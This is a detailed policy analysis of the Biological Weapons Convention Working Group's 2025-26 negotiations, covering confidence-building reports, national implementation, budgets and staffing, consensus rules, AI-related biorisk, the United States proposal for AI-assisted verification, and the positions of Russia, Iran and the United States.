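Russia has proposed adding a part to Form A for military biomedical activities that a state party carries out in another country. It argued in August 2025 that states doing such work leave it out of their reports. The proposal fits with Russia's accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

There is a reasonable case for the idea, whatever Russia's motives. If one country's army pays for research in another, the work may go unreported because the host regards it as foreign and the sponsor reports only what it does at home. But much would depend on how the form defined military work. If a defence ministry paid a health institute in a partner country to survey ticks for disease, Russia might call this military work while the two governments called it public health, and a form meant to reduce suspicion would cause a new dispute.

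Governments already use the reports to raise such suspicions. In the same debate, Belarus asked for more information about Biocity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania, and said it hoped Lithuania would supply the details through the confidence-building measures.

Other governments put more emphasis on voluntary transparency measures. In a peer review, for example, experts from several countries examine how another country applies the treaty. Germany suggested peer reviews of legislation and visits to laboratories, and Argentina said it had explored a regional peer review within the Organization of American States. Supporters think these exercises could also test ideas for verification, while opponents think they distract from negotiating formal verification measures.

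The October draft encouraged voluntary measures and proposed an online collection of lessons from them. It also said they were no substitute for verification, but this did not satisfy the opponents. By February 2026 the two disputes had become linked. CBW Events reported that delegates had strongly opposed a list of past proposals for voluntary measures, and that some delegations replied that the text should then not list proposals for the forms either. Laurent Masmejean of Switzerland and Angel Horna of Peru consulted delegations in the room but found no solution.

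In August Russia pressed for wording that would have states parties consider proposals already made, including its own. On 21 August delegates accepted a compromise from Peru that gave something to both sides. According to a United Nations transcript, the Peruvian facilitator said the first part of the text kept wording that delegates had already accepted and added a reference to one proposal on the forms. The second part took up other ideas from that week's talks, and the third mentioned transparency measures and exercises. The United States and Iran both asked for a few more hours.

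With that paragraph, the whole section on confidence-building became green. The compromise seems to mention the rival proposals without adopting any of them. No government would have to declare military work abroad or receive visitors, and Russia could raise its form again in the first review.

### What the draft asks of national law

The duty in Article IV to prohibit and prevent biological weapons activities covers private companies and universities as well as government laboratories. This matters because, as Guthrie points out, companies have supplied illicit weapons networks without their governments knowing. Some countries have no specific law because their parliaments have had other priorities. Others have a law but lack the money or staff to enforce it.

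In the October draft, the BWC Working Group encourages governments to:

- establish national contact points for the treaty;
- review and update their rules on dual-use materials and technologies, those with both peaceful and hostile uses;
- develop voluntary codes of conduct, and standards for managing biological risks in laboratories;
- educate scientists and others about the treaty;
- encourage private laboratories to follow the highest possible safety and security standards.

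The Implementation Support Unit would help governments that asked, through a programme that relied on contributions of money, goods and expertise.

Little of this is new. The 2011 Review Conference already noted the value of voluntary laboratory standards, education and codes of conduct. Many countries also have contact points already, since officials from about 90 states parties attended the 2024 workshop. The draft's wording is weaker than that of Article IV, which says states "shall" take the necessary measures. On private laboratories, the draft encourages governments to encourage others to act. A government with no law against making biological weapons would already be breaching a binding obligation, and the draft sets no deadline for passing such a law.

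The language is soft partly because states parties have different ideas of what a government should do. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes how these differences affected the wording on education. A single text has to suit governments that run most of their country's universities and can order them to teach biosecurity, as well as governments that leave the curriculum to universities and may only be able to recommend it.

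Delegates also disagreed about whether to call the recommended activities "voluntary". Western European delegations argued that the word was unnecessary after "encourage" and might weaken the recommendation. Russia wanted the text to distinguish clearly between obligations and voluntary measures, because it could become part of a Review Conference decision. Russia's concern is understandable given the long argument over whether the annual reports are obligatory. But repeating "voluntary" throughout a section on national law could make governments forget that Article IV is binding.

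The paragraph on education and awareness became green in February 2026. A more useful recommendation might be to give contact points the legal power to collect information from ministries, laboratories and companies. This would address one of the obstacles Feakes described and tell a government more about what it has to regulate. The October draft gives contact points several tasks but does not recommend that power.

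### The Tianjin guidelines

Delegates have argued more about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code, than about most of the advice on national law. The code's ten principles for scientists and their institutions cover matters such as risk assessment, training and the publication of sensitive results. Tianjin University in China, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, completed the code in 2021.

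In 2022 the United States backed the unsuccessful proposal to endorse the guidelines. Under the October 2025 draft, states parties would "welcome" them as one of several useful models for voluntary use. That December the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed the guidelines without mentioning any others.

Delegates could have met the objection the United States raised in December by adding other guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidance on responsible use of the life sciences, which some had already pointed to. By August 2026, however, the United States wanted to delete the sentence about the Tianjin guidelines altogether, which its earlier objection does not fully explain. The change fits a wider shift in American policy since 2022, but CBW Events does not record a reason for it.

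By then the draft used a weaker verb, "acknowledge". Iran proposed the still weaker "take note". China replied that an earlier version had said "endorse" and that China could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Russia also opposed the American position, at least in part.

The choice of verb would make almost no difference in a laboratory. A university can adopt the guidelines today without the treaty's approval, and even an endorsement would not require it to. China would benefit from a favourable mention, which would give a Chinese initiative some standing under the treaty. The United States would lose little by accepting "acknowledge", particularly if the text also named other codes.

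## Would the Convention get an organisation, more staff and a larger budget?

The draft report would give the treaty more staff and a larger budget, but it leaves the question of a separate organisation for later. The Implementation Support Unit now has four posts, and the fourth lasts only until 2027.

The annual budget for the whole treaty is about $2 million. This is calculated from the unit's estimate of $600,000 a year for the verification working group, which CBW Events put at roughly 30 per cent of the current budget. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a budget of roughly €80 million a year, about forty times as much, but it also pays for inspectors and a laboratory.

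### What would the package cost?

Guthrie wrote in August 2025, in reflections marked as personal, that the first phase of strengthening the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget. This phase would include the two mechanisms and the verification group, but Guthrie gave no breakdown. The figure is probably based on papers the support unit presented that month. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a catalogue of documents, lists separate cost estimates for cooperation, science, confidence-building, verification and national implementation, and an overall estimate dated 20 August.

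It is unclear whether "two to three times" means the new total or an addition to what states already pay. It is also unclear whether the figure includes cooperation projects, since delegates were still arguing that month over whether compulsory contributions should pay for them. The figure almost certainly excludes the cost of verification itself. The unit's $600,000 would pay for meetings about verification but not for any extra staff time. Nobody has estimated the cost of declarations, visits or investigations, though CBW Events expected them to cost far more than the group.

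States parties divide the budget according to the UN scale of assessments, which runs from a floor of 0.001 per cent for the smallest and poorest countries to a ceiling of 22 per cent for the United States. The table shows what three contributors would pay each year. The last row assumes that the package costs three times the current budget and is added to it. Actual shares would be slightly higher, because a few UN members are not party to the treaty.

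| Annual budget | United States (22%) | A country at 0.4% | A country at the floor (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$2 million (now)** | $440,000 | $8,000 | $20 |
| **$4 million** | $880,000 | $16,000 | $40 |
| **$6 million** | $1,320,000 | $24,000 | $60 |
| **$8 million** | $1,760,000 | $32,000 | $80 |

These sums are small for a national government, but many governments apply a "zero-growth" rule to the budgets of international bodies, and their finance ministries will notice a bill that has doubled or tripled. Guthrie advised delegations in August 2025 to start warning their finance ministries. By December many delegations were already finding it hard to get the increases approved at home.

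Meyer told delegates that month that the percentages might "appear striking" but that the treaty's institutions would still be tiny compared with those of the nuclear and chemical regimes. Bencini had said more bluntly in August that there was "a complete imbalance" between the risk and the money states had been willing to spend. Both arguments are sound, though limited, and will probably persuade diplomats in Geneva more easily than the officials who set the zero-growth rule.

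### Why is the number of staff blank?

The Working Group's October 2025 draft would keep the fourth post and add three more, for a total of seven. According to CBW Events, delegates accepted the paragraph on expanding the unit in February 2026 but left the staff numbers blank, because they could not know how many people the unit needed until they had settled its tasks.

The possible tasks include running the online portal, monitoring cooperation projects and servicing the new bodies. Delegates noticed in December 2025 that the text on annual reports gave the unit more work but no extra funding.

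Leaving the number blank lets delegates agree on the work before they argue about the cost. But a government could accept all the tasks and then refuse the posts, leaving the unit to do the extra work with four people, or three if the 2027 conference also failed to extend the newest post.

The October draft would also make the unit harder to close, which may matter more than the number of posts. At present a single state could close the unit by refusing to renew its mandate. Under the draft, the unit would continue "unless decided otherwise by States Parties", so any one state could block its closure. Each Review Conference would still review the unit's performance.

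### A five-year budget, and states that do not pay

The October draft would have each Review Conference adopt a budget for the next five years, including the cost of the following conference. States parties would still receive a bill every year. The annual meeting is currently supposed to deal with the budget, but it has not properly discussed it since 2022. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled budgetary matters for 17 December 2025, the last of three days, but the meeting closed on the first day.

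Two reserves would protect the treaty's finances against shortfalls. The draft would add 5 per cent to the cost estimates to cover overruns and unplanned spending. It would also set a target of a full year's costs for the Working Capital Fund, which supplies cash during the year.

With today's budget, the 5 per cent would come to $100,000 a year and the fund's target would be $2 million. If the United States withheld its share for a year, the gap would be more than four times that $100,000. A full fund could cover such a gap for about four and a half years, but payments into it would remain voluntary, so it might never be full.

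The draft urges states in arrears to pay, and says that a payment plan "may be proposed" to any state that has not met its commitments for three or more consecutive years. It does not specify who would propose the plan or what would happen if the state refused. In August 2025 delegates discussed barring such states from the cooperation mechanism. CBW Events reported that the idea had fairly weak support and that opponents saw it as another barrier for poor countries. Meyer then moved the subject from the cooperation text to the finance section, and most delegations accepted the move.

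The mild approach makes sense for the smallest contributors. A country paying the minimum that missed three years of payments would owe about $60 at present rates, and it would be absurd to exclude it from a $200,000 training course over that sum. But the draft has no stronger remedy for a large contributor, whose missed payments could force the cancellation of meetings.

### May the annual meeting take decisions?

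Even with a five-year budget, some spending decisions would have to be made between budgets. If experts wanted a temporary working group on a new technique in 2029, for example, someone would have to approve the money. Delegates disagree on whether the annual Meeting of States Parties could do so.

The annual meeting already has some powers. In 2022 the Review Conference made it responsible for managing the programme of work, "including taking necessary actions with respect to budgetary, financial and organisational matters", according to a document published by UNODA. The conference asked the meeting only to "consider" other subjects, such as the support unit's annual report. The dispute is therefore mainly about substantive decisions and what "organisational matters" covers.

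Some delegations insist that only a Review Conference can take decisions under the treaty. They can point out that Article XII provides for a Review Conference and that the treaty does not mention an annual meeting. Others reply that a Review Conference can delegate any of its powers. In August 2025 one speaker asked why states parties should be trusted to decide wisely only once every five years, when the same states attend both the annual meetings and the Review Conferences.

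Whether the annual meeting could take substantive decisions would affect the cooperation mechanism most. The mechanism's Advisory Group would approve projects during the annual meeting, and delegates have generally accepted that the group could not have greater powers than the meeting itself. If the meeting could not take such decisions, it is hard to see how anyone could approve a project.

Even a meeting with full powers might be unable to use them. Russia has objected every year since 2023 to the terms on which observers may take part, so the annual meeting has not been able to adopt its rules of procedure. Without rules it cannot hold a substantive debate. In December 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting to look for a way round the objection. After 90 minutes of talks, she announced that the meeting would be purely procedural. About a dozen delegations then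 spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. If this happened again after 2027, the cooperation fund could have money and a list of projects but no meeting able to approve them.

That same month delegates discussed giving the Review Conference permanent rules of procedure, so that each conference would not have to adopt them again. Doing the same for the annual meeting would remove the opportunity that Russia has used, but Russia would have to agree to the change.

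### What if a Review Conference cannot agree?

The draft gives Review Conferences several tasks that other bodies depend on, such as appointing the 25 scientists on the Reporting Committee. In February 2026, delegates asked what would happen if a conference failed to complete one of these tasks. If the 2032 conference could not agree on a list of scientists, for instance, the committee might have no members until 2037.

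States parties could follow the example of 2016, when the Review Conference passed its unfinished work programme to the 2017 annual meeting. This allowed them to agree on a programme for 2018 to 2020 after one year instead of five.

The precedent has a limit, because the 2016 conference at least agreed to hand over the task, which a completely deadlocked conference could not do. States parties could avoid this problem by specifying in the 2027 decision that any task a Review Conference leaves unfinished passes automatically to the next annual meeting.

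An automatic handover would only give states parties another chance to agree within about a year. Every state would keep its veto, since the annual meeting also works by consensus, so resistance to the handover is hard to explain on principle. Some governments may resist it because they want concessions and have more leverage when the alternative is a five-year wait. Small ministries may also find it easier to prepare for one large conference than to watch for important decisions every December.

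### Should every new body work by consensus?

A few delegations want every new body to decide by consensus. Their case is strongest for decisions that impose duties on states. A government outvoted on inspections might refuse to admit the inspectors or leave the treaty, and the system would then fail to cover one of the countries where it was most needed. Consensus also protects small states from packages that larger ones have arranged among themselves.

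In personal reflections on the December 2025 session, Guthrie recalled that after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, a number of delegations wanted to continue the talks, but the need for consensus prevented it. Guthrie wondered how many of the delegations now pressing for consensus everywhere had taken the opposite position then. Even if a majority had been able to complete it without the United States, the protocol would have left out the country with some of the largest biodefence programmes.

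The two sides in the dispute over consensus often have different kinds of decision in mind. A new legal duty needs the consent of every state that has to carry it out, but routine matters such as choosing meeting dates, filling a vacant seat or approving a laboratory course do not. If these also require consensus, a single objection can stop work that nearly everyone wants. The new bodies could require consensus for their final recommendations and allow a vote on routine matters if a serious attempt to agree fails. This compromise would itself need the consent of the governments that now insist on consensus for everything.

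In February, Meyer asked Husham Ahmed to lead a small group on the question, but the CBW Events reports on the August session record no agreement on consensus or the role of the annual meeting.

### A support unit or a real organisation?

Many states parties want more than a support unit. At the December 2023 session, a number of them suggested that the Working Group recommend a dedicated organisation, according to a United Nations working paper whose ten co-sponsors include Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Many delegations added that "form follows function", meaning that states should first decide what the organisation would do. It might need a few dozen analysts if it only collected declarations, but inspecting factories would require trained teams, laboratories and a legal right of entry.

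Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an international agency for biological safety to the UN General Assembly in 2020. The agency would answer to the Security Council, which could expose it to the same vetoes that weaken Article VI. A diplomat from Kazakhstan was also among the first Friends of the Chair for the negotiations on this topic, according to BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023).

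In December 2025, Kazakhstan added a reference to an "international agency for biological security" to the verification text, but this does not commit anyone to creating one. The October draft already included a request that states "continue to explore and develop options" for a dedicated organisation or other international agency, but it specified no tasks, budget or deadline for such a body.

Some delegations worry that a larger support unit would become a substitute for an organisation. In December 2025 one asked for explicit wording that expanding the unit would not prejudice the creation of a dedicated institution. Russia objected to naming the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as the home of the cooperation fund, because states would have to change the text once the treaty had its own organisation. Others replied that creating an organisation would take a decade or more even if negotiations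 on a legal instrument began at once, and that the decision to create it could also move the fund.

The worry has some basis, because a government that has just tripled its contribution may be unwilling to discuss a much larger one. But there is little sign that keeping the unit small has brought an organisation closer. It had three posts from 2006 to 2022, and states parties did not create an organisation in those years. Bencini regards the two mechanisms as a first step towards a firmer institutional framework, and they cannot run without staff. A larger unit would also give states parties experience of managing projects and scientific advice before they had to design something bigger. The explicit wording requested in December would cost nothing and would answer most of the objection.

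## How did artificial intelligence enter the deliberations?

Since 2023, delegates to the Working Group have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as a scientific development that could make diseases easier to treat and biological weapons easier to build. Concern about the risks has strengthened the case for a science mechanism. Separately, in September 2025, President Donald Trump proposed using AI to check whether states comply with the treaty. His proposal has drawn high-level attention to verification, but the United States has given few details of how it would work.

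### A development to review

Delegates spent three days on science in August 2023. They cited AI more often than any other example from outside biology, according to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023). AI tools could find cheaper ways to develop new drugs, but also to make germs more infectious or harder to treat. By recognising patterns in health data, they could also give earlier warning of an outbreak. Delegates were already concerned that many biological techniques had become cheap enough for more industries to adopt and for some people to try on their own.

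In that debate, delegates referred most often to papers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran. The British paper gave examples of advances relevant to the treaty. A year later Britain submitted a second set of examples, under a title listed by CBW Events that described them as "worthy of review". Governments could do little more than volunteer such lists, because the treaty has no body to assess them.

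Guthrie has used AI as an example of why listing scientific developments is not enough, first in CBW Events' *A return to scientific and technological developments* (2024) and again in 2025, when he wrote that some implications of AI were already apparent but more were likely to emerge. A national paper can report that a new AI model designs proteins, for example, but governments also need to know whether the model changes who could make a weapon and whether they should update their laws because of it.

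In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups met for two days in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a meeting of the treaty's future science advisory mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) calls this a proof-of-concept exercise. The experts considered the benefits and risks of AI for both biosecurity and international cooperation. AI was a good test subject because some governments mainly want the mechanism to warn them of threats, while others mainly want it to help them benefit from new technology. The meeting report, also by the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), cites North Macedonia's draft rules of procedure for a science body, which it had submitted to the 2022 Review Conference.

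### Why delegates wanted "technology-agnostic" text

Although delegates often mentioned AI, many did not want to write it into the treaty's decisions. Some paragraphs of Meyer's rolling text named particular technologies. When delegates discussed the text in August 2025, several warned against being too specific, according to CBW Events. The text was meant to become a decision of a Review Conference or Special Conference, and new concerns would emerge after its adoption. Some said the text should be "technology-agnostic", meaning that it should apply to any technology.

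The best argument for this approach is that Article I itself has no list to go out of date. If the 1991 Review Conference had told a science body to study a fixed list of techniques, the list would have left out today's AI models and CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that scientists developed two decades later.

Khotcholava (2026) gives another reason to keep the text broad. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, which UNIDIR published two weeks before the Tenth Session, argues that biological threats now include AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and to materiel (equipment and supplies), and that measures under the treaty should cover the whole range. A text written mainly around AI could draw attention away from a crop disease that an attacker could spread without advanced technology.

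A final report could cover AI without naming it. The seven topics in the BWC Working Group's mandate do not name any technology, and the proposed science mechanism could review AI under similarly neutral wording. Article I applies to an AI-designed virus just as it does to a natural one.

The treaty applies less clearly to the AI model itself. A model is not a germ or a toxin, and a general tool for designing proteins is not equipment designed for hostile use. But a government that used the tool to design a weapon would be developing a weapon, which Article I prohibits. Article IV requires each government to prevent companies and individuals on its territory from doing the same. The treaty does not specify whether a government must restrict the release of a model that could help both vaccine researchers and weapon makers, and adding the words "artificial intelligence" to the report would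 not settle that question.

Neutral wording might let one government keep AI off the agenda, whereas a decision that named AI would require the science mechanism to study it. The 2027 Review Conference could avoid this problem by keeping the permanent rules neutral and choosing AI as one of the first themes for review. The next conference could then change the theme without changing the rules.

### The warnings of 2026

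Meyer presented AI as a reason for urgency when he opened the Ninth Session on 17 August 2026. According to CBW Events, he cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said this showed that combining AI and biology was creating security problems as well as opportunities for medicine. He warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand them and prevent misuse, and told delegates that closing it was "precisely why our work here matters".

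He did not name the research. In one well-known example from September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of these viruses worked when the team made them in the laboratory. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors may one day use similar viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The experiment did not test whether AI could design a virus that is dangerous to people.

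On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument in a video message to the opening of the Tenth Session. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he warned that the tools behind medical breakthroughs were also making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". He said technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". He urged delegates to agree on the report that week and asked states to give the new mechanisms the people and resources they would need.

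David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix write in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that new mechanisms will matter only if states parties have the resources, expertise and political support to use them. They say the small groups of August 2026 made measurable progress on the science mechanism, especially on its reporting schedule. They suggest that non-governmental organisations can help by explaining complex science in terms that delegations can act on.

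The reporting schedule matters especially for AI because models improve within months. In August, delegates accepted yearly reporting, which would give the experts' advice less time to go out of date.

Researchers outside the treaty are already building tools that could help sooner. UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit presented several of them at a side event during the Ninth Session. RAND, an American research organisation, has a graded scale of risk for AI-enabled biological tools such as protein-design software. The scale is meant to identify the most dangerous capabilities early without broadly restricting responsible research. A project by the biosecurity organisation IBBIS helps companies that make DNA to order check for risky sequences. These checks matter for AI because someone who has designed a virus on a computer still has to make it, and may need to buy the DNA.

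Governments could use such tools to carry out their duties under Article IV without waiting for the Working Group to finish. But they would need to know the tools existed and have people able to use them, which is part of the case for a common source of advice.

### What did the United States propose?

The idea of using AI for verification came from the American president. In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* on 23 September 2025, Trump (2025) announced that the United States would head a multinational campaign to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said that reckless experiments overseas had caused the pandemic, an explanation that scientists and governments still dispute, and that many countries were continuing dangerous research.

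The proposal surprised specialists because the United States had ended the verification talks in 2001. It took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The article notes that Trump went off script to talk about nuclear weapons and AI, but not about the treaty or verification, and concludes that he had no concrete system in mind.

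Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was more hopeful. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agreed that AI alone could not solve the verification problem, but saw the speech as a political signal from a country that had long resisted many proposals to strengthen the treaty. Russia had also quickly called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to spend less time on the technical flaws and to find uses of AI that would keep the administration interested. For instance, the United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their annual reports, which would support cooperation under Article X and promote American technology.

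A month after Trump proposed a single verification system in his speech, American officials described a broader plan. The United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 22 October that it would apply "modern tools—especially AI" to the treaty. It invited others to help develop a "suite" of tools for enforcement and implementation as well as verification.

The fullest public explanation came on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime side event in Geneva. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised to discuss questions as basic as "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security. As The Trench reports, he said AI could strengthen implementation, improve compliance and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He suggested several uses:

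- helping governments to collect information for their annual reports and fill in the forms;
- identifying research that might be a cause for concern;
- monitoring supply chains, detecting an attack early and investigating who was responsible;
- improving checks on orders for DNA.

Most of these would help a government manage risks in its own country but would not show other governments whether it was hiding a weapons programme. DiNanno returned to verification at the end of his speech and called for "new thinking", but did not say there what part AI would play. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described other uses, such as drug development and tracking pandemics.

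The Trench criticised both the content and the setting. Its author, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, recalled only three earlier visits by American officials of this rank, in 2001, 2009 and 2011, and all three officials spoke in the meeting itself. The criticism of the setting seems a little harsh, because Russia's objections had prevented substantive debate at that day's annual meeting. In CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Guthrie notes that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved, but takes DiNanno's attendance as a sign of how much political attention the proposal was getting.

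That attention did not quickly produce a text for delegates to negotiate. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December 2025 session. The UN timetable for the Eighth Session lists a side event on 12 February 2026, *BWC Industry and AI* (United Nations, 2026). When the Ninth Session opened in August, its only working paper was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The American interventions on verification that CBW Events recorded in 2026 were about which articles a system should cover and whether it should be legally binding. The opportunity Fluegel described may still exist, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used it.

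### What could an AI system check?

Few officials read other countries' annual reports, but a language model could compare each report with the previous year's and list missing answers and unexplained changes. If a vaccine factory reported two large fermenters one year and six the next, an analyst could ask about the difference. This could save the Implementation Support Unit time, but it would reveal nothing about a factory that the government had left out of its report.

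The system would need other information to find omissions. Fluegel suggests scanning open sources for signs of covert weapons programmes. Such a search might compare a declaration with scientific articles, company records and satellite images. If a government reported no high-containment laboratory but its scientists had published experiments that required one, the government would need to explain the contradiction. This use would meet political resistance, since Iran has already opposed using open sources to analyse the annual reports.

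A more technical use is monitoring production. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg are developing a method in a project called VERIBIO, which UNIDIR describes as at an early stage. Their AI model checks for differences from the expected "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain. A difference might mean that someone has replaced the declared strain with one that produces a harmful agent. The researchers are also looking for ways to protect confidential manufacturing details.

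This kind of anomaly detection suits biology because a model can learn what normal production looks like from ordinary factories, and nobody has enough confirmed examples of secret weapons programmes to train a model to recognise them directly. But a factory can depart from its normal pattern for innocent reasons, such as a new ingredient or a faulty sensor. The method also requires access to the factory, so governments would first have to agree on declarations or visits.

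States should therefore decide what they want to check before they choose a tool. *Bio weapons*, a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, proposes that states and civil society experts first define the objectives of a verification mechanism and then design tools that are affordable and politically acceptable. VERTIC, a London verification organisation, and King's College London have done some of the groundwork without relying on AI. In hypothetical cases, they mapped the steps a state might take to acquire a weapon and the signs each step would leave. They found important gaps when they tested the existing annual reports against these signs, and an AI system that read only those reports would have the same gaps.

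### Could governments trust the results?

Even an accurate system could produce many false alarms, because secret weapons programmes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that it screened 10,000 laboratories and factories, of which 10 were hiding weapons work. If it detected 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other sites, it would flag nine violators and about 100 innocent sites. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, and one violator would be missed. The real error rates would be hard to measure because there are so few known programmes to test the system on.

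A flag could therefore justify a question or perhaps a visit, but not an accusation. Flags would still be useful if there were inspectors to follow them up. Without inspectors, a government could publicise a flag against a rival, and the rival would have no accepted way to clear its name.

Governments and companies often want to protect the information that would be most useful for verification. Many annual reports are open only to other states parties, so even a simple tool for reading them would need rules on who could run it and keep the data. A vaccine maker might be even more reluctant to share its production records. VERIBIO's approach is one possible solution, in which a monitoring system could keep the records inside the factory and report to inspectors only whether the process looked normal.

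If an AI system protects a company's secrets by showing inspectors only that something is abnormal, they cannot explain why they are suspicious, and the government they question cannot easily answer them. Many AI models are already hard to interpret, even for people who can see all the data, and hiding the data could make this worse. The October 2025 draft calls for methods that provide credible evidence, and an unexplained score would hardly qualify. A system could instead show the records behind each flag and leave the judgement to human analysts, but this would disclose more of what the company wanted to keep secret.

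Trump promised an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but did not say who would build or run it. Russia or Iran would have reason to doubt an American system that flagged their laboratories, just as the United States would probably doubt a Chinese one. States parties could develop a common system and let every government examine the code, but they would then have to prevent a violator from using the code to practise avoiding detection.

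SIPRI (2026) discusses several of these concerns in a study of how AI and distributed ledgers could support the ban on biological weapons. A distributed ledger is a record that many parties share, so that none of them can secretly change it. The study treats data integrity, human oversight and the balance between transparency and security as issues for all such uses. A ledger could show that nobody had altered a declaration after a government submitted it, but not that the declaration was true. An AI system that relied on false data could give false reassurance.

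American officials have acknowledged some of the difficulties. DiNanno said at the December event that AI raised political, legal and technical challenges. The Energy Department's scientific adviser added that new tools would replace old ones, that users would have to keep checking the tools' reliability, and that the quality of the data was critical. But when a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification, ensure it worked and prevent a loss of confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions, according to The Trench.

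The Georgetown Security Studies Review expects political and technical obstacles to the proposal, but considers some uses that fit within the treaty worth testing. The annual reports would be a good place to start. With the consent of the governments concerned, the support unit could check the same set of reports with an AI tool and with its own staff, then compare the results. Limiting the tool to those reports would avoid Iran's objection to open sources. The test would also give states parties some idea of how often the tool was wrong before any of them had to answer a suspicion it raised.

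## Which states want what, and who is holding out?

The usual account, that Russia and Iran are holding up a willing majority, fits 2024 well but 2026 less well. In August 2026, CBW Events named them as the two delegations that had raised objections at recent sessions, and reported that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft report. But the United States opposed several measures almost alone that year, and exporting countries still refused to let others review their licensing decisions.

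### Russia

Russia has said for years that it wants a legally binding protocol that covers every article of the treaty and includes verification. At the 2021 annual meeting, the Russian Federation (2021) said that, "being realistic", it did not expect talks on a protocol to begin, because one delegation would not yield. It promoted smaller steps instead, above all an open-ended working group. In October 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry named the United States as the country that had blocked a protocol since 2001.

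Russia also wants the United States and Ukraine to answer for laboratories that it says they used for military work. In his December 2024 statement, Vorontsov complained that they had not responded, although Russia had called their answers insufficient in 2022. He said Russia would keep demanding action and called the matter an irritant that hinders work under the treaty.

Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov again brought up military biological work abroad in September 2026, in a video message to a seminar on the treaty. He also said Russia favours a mechanism under the treaty to assess advances in biology, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026). A month earlier, however, his delegation had held back parts of the science text.

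Russia contributes to the drafting. In August 2025 it submitted papers on the principles of both mechanisms, and CBW Events lists no other paper on science from that session. But Russia can seem in no hurry. CBW Events reports that on the fourth day of the February 2026 session, the Russian delegation suggested that delegates were only giving the text a "first reading", which Meyer firmly rejected. Russia was partly right, because the December plenary had stopped on page 21 of 29, but delegates had held three rounds of informal consultations since then.

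### Iran

Iran wants a single, comprehensive outcome. In the statement Iran prepared for the 2025 annual meeting, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini* (2025), Bahreini promised to work constructively until the group adopted a "comprehensive report" that strengthened every aspect of the treaty. He argued that governments must lift sanctions without delay, and that a cooperation mechanism can succeed only if it has the power to address them. He also called for a binding instrument that would regulate export controls and provide for verification.

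War has made these demands harder to negotiate. Bahreini accused Israel of attacking Iranian vaccine and public health facilities in June 2025. According to Xinhua's *Iranian, Russian FMs discuss regional developments* (2026), Israel and the United States jointly attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two weeks after the Eighth Session closed. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, with 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. That period ended on 17 August, the day the Ninth Session opened.

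Even so, Iranian and American delegates sat in the same small group on sanctions that week and accepted some new wording. Meyer joked that "we can have agreement between USA and Iran" when both countries asked for more time to study the paragraph on annual reports.

The text Iran has accepted so far is much milder than Bahreini's statement, since it does not oblige anyone to lift a sanction. Some of Iran's demands therefore look like opening bids. Iran could still refuse the whole report if it gets too little on sanctions, as it refused most of the 2022 package.

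### The August understanding between Russia and Iran

A week before the Ninth Session, Russia and Iran met at what CBW Events calls ministerial level. In their communiqué, they said they would cooperate more fully in a range of forums, including the Biological Weapons Convention. RIA Novosti's *Россия и Иран провели межмидовские консультации* (2026), published on 11 August, is probably about the same meeting. It describes arms control consultations between the two foreign ministries, so the participants may have been officials rather than ministers.

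Russia and Iran already worked together on sanctions. IntelliNews' *Russia signs foreign ministry cooperation plan with Iran* reports that they pledged to support international initiatives against coercive measures.

Iran and Russia seem to disagree about how much to rely on the Security Council. Iran's ambassador, Ali Bahreini, complained about repeated vetoes there and asked for procedures that would let emergency aid start without waiting for the Council. Russia holds a veto, and its proposal on investigations relies on Article VI, under which complaints go to the Council.

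CBW Events does not describe any paragraph that Iran and Russia blocked together in August. Their understanding could still matter in December, because if Iran got wording on sanctions that it could accept but then waited for Russia to agree, other governments would have made a concession without getting a report.

### The United States

American policy has changed direction more than once. The Biden administration reopened the subject of verification in 2021 and accepted the idea of a cooperation body in 2022. In December 2024 it proposed compulsory visits to some laboratories and co-sponsored the paper in favour of adopting both mechanisms early.

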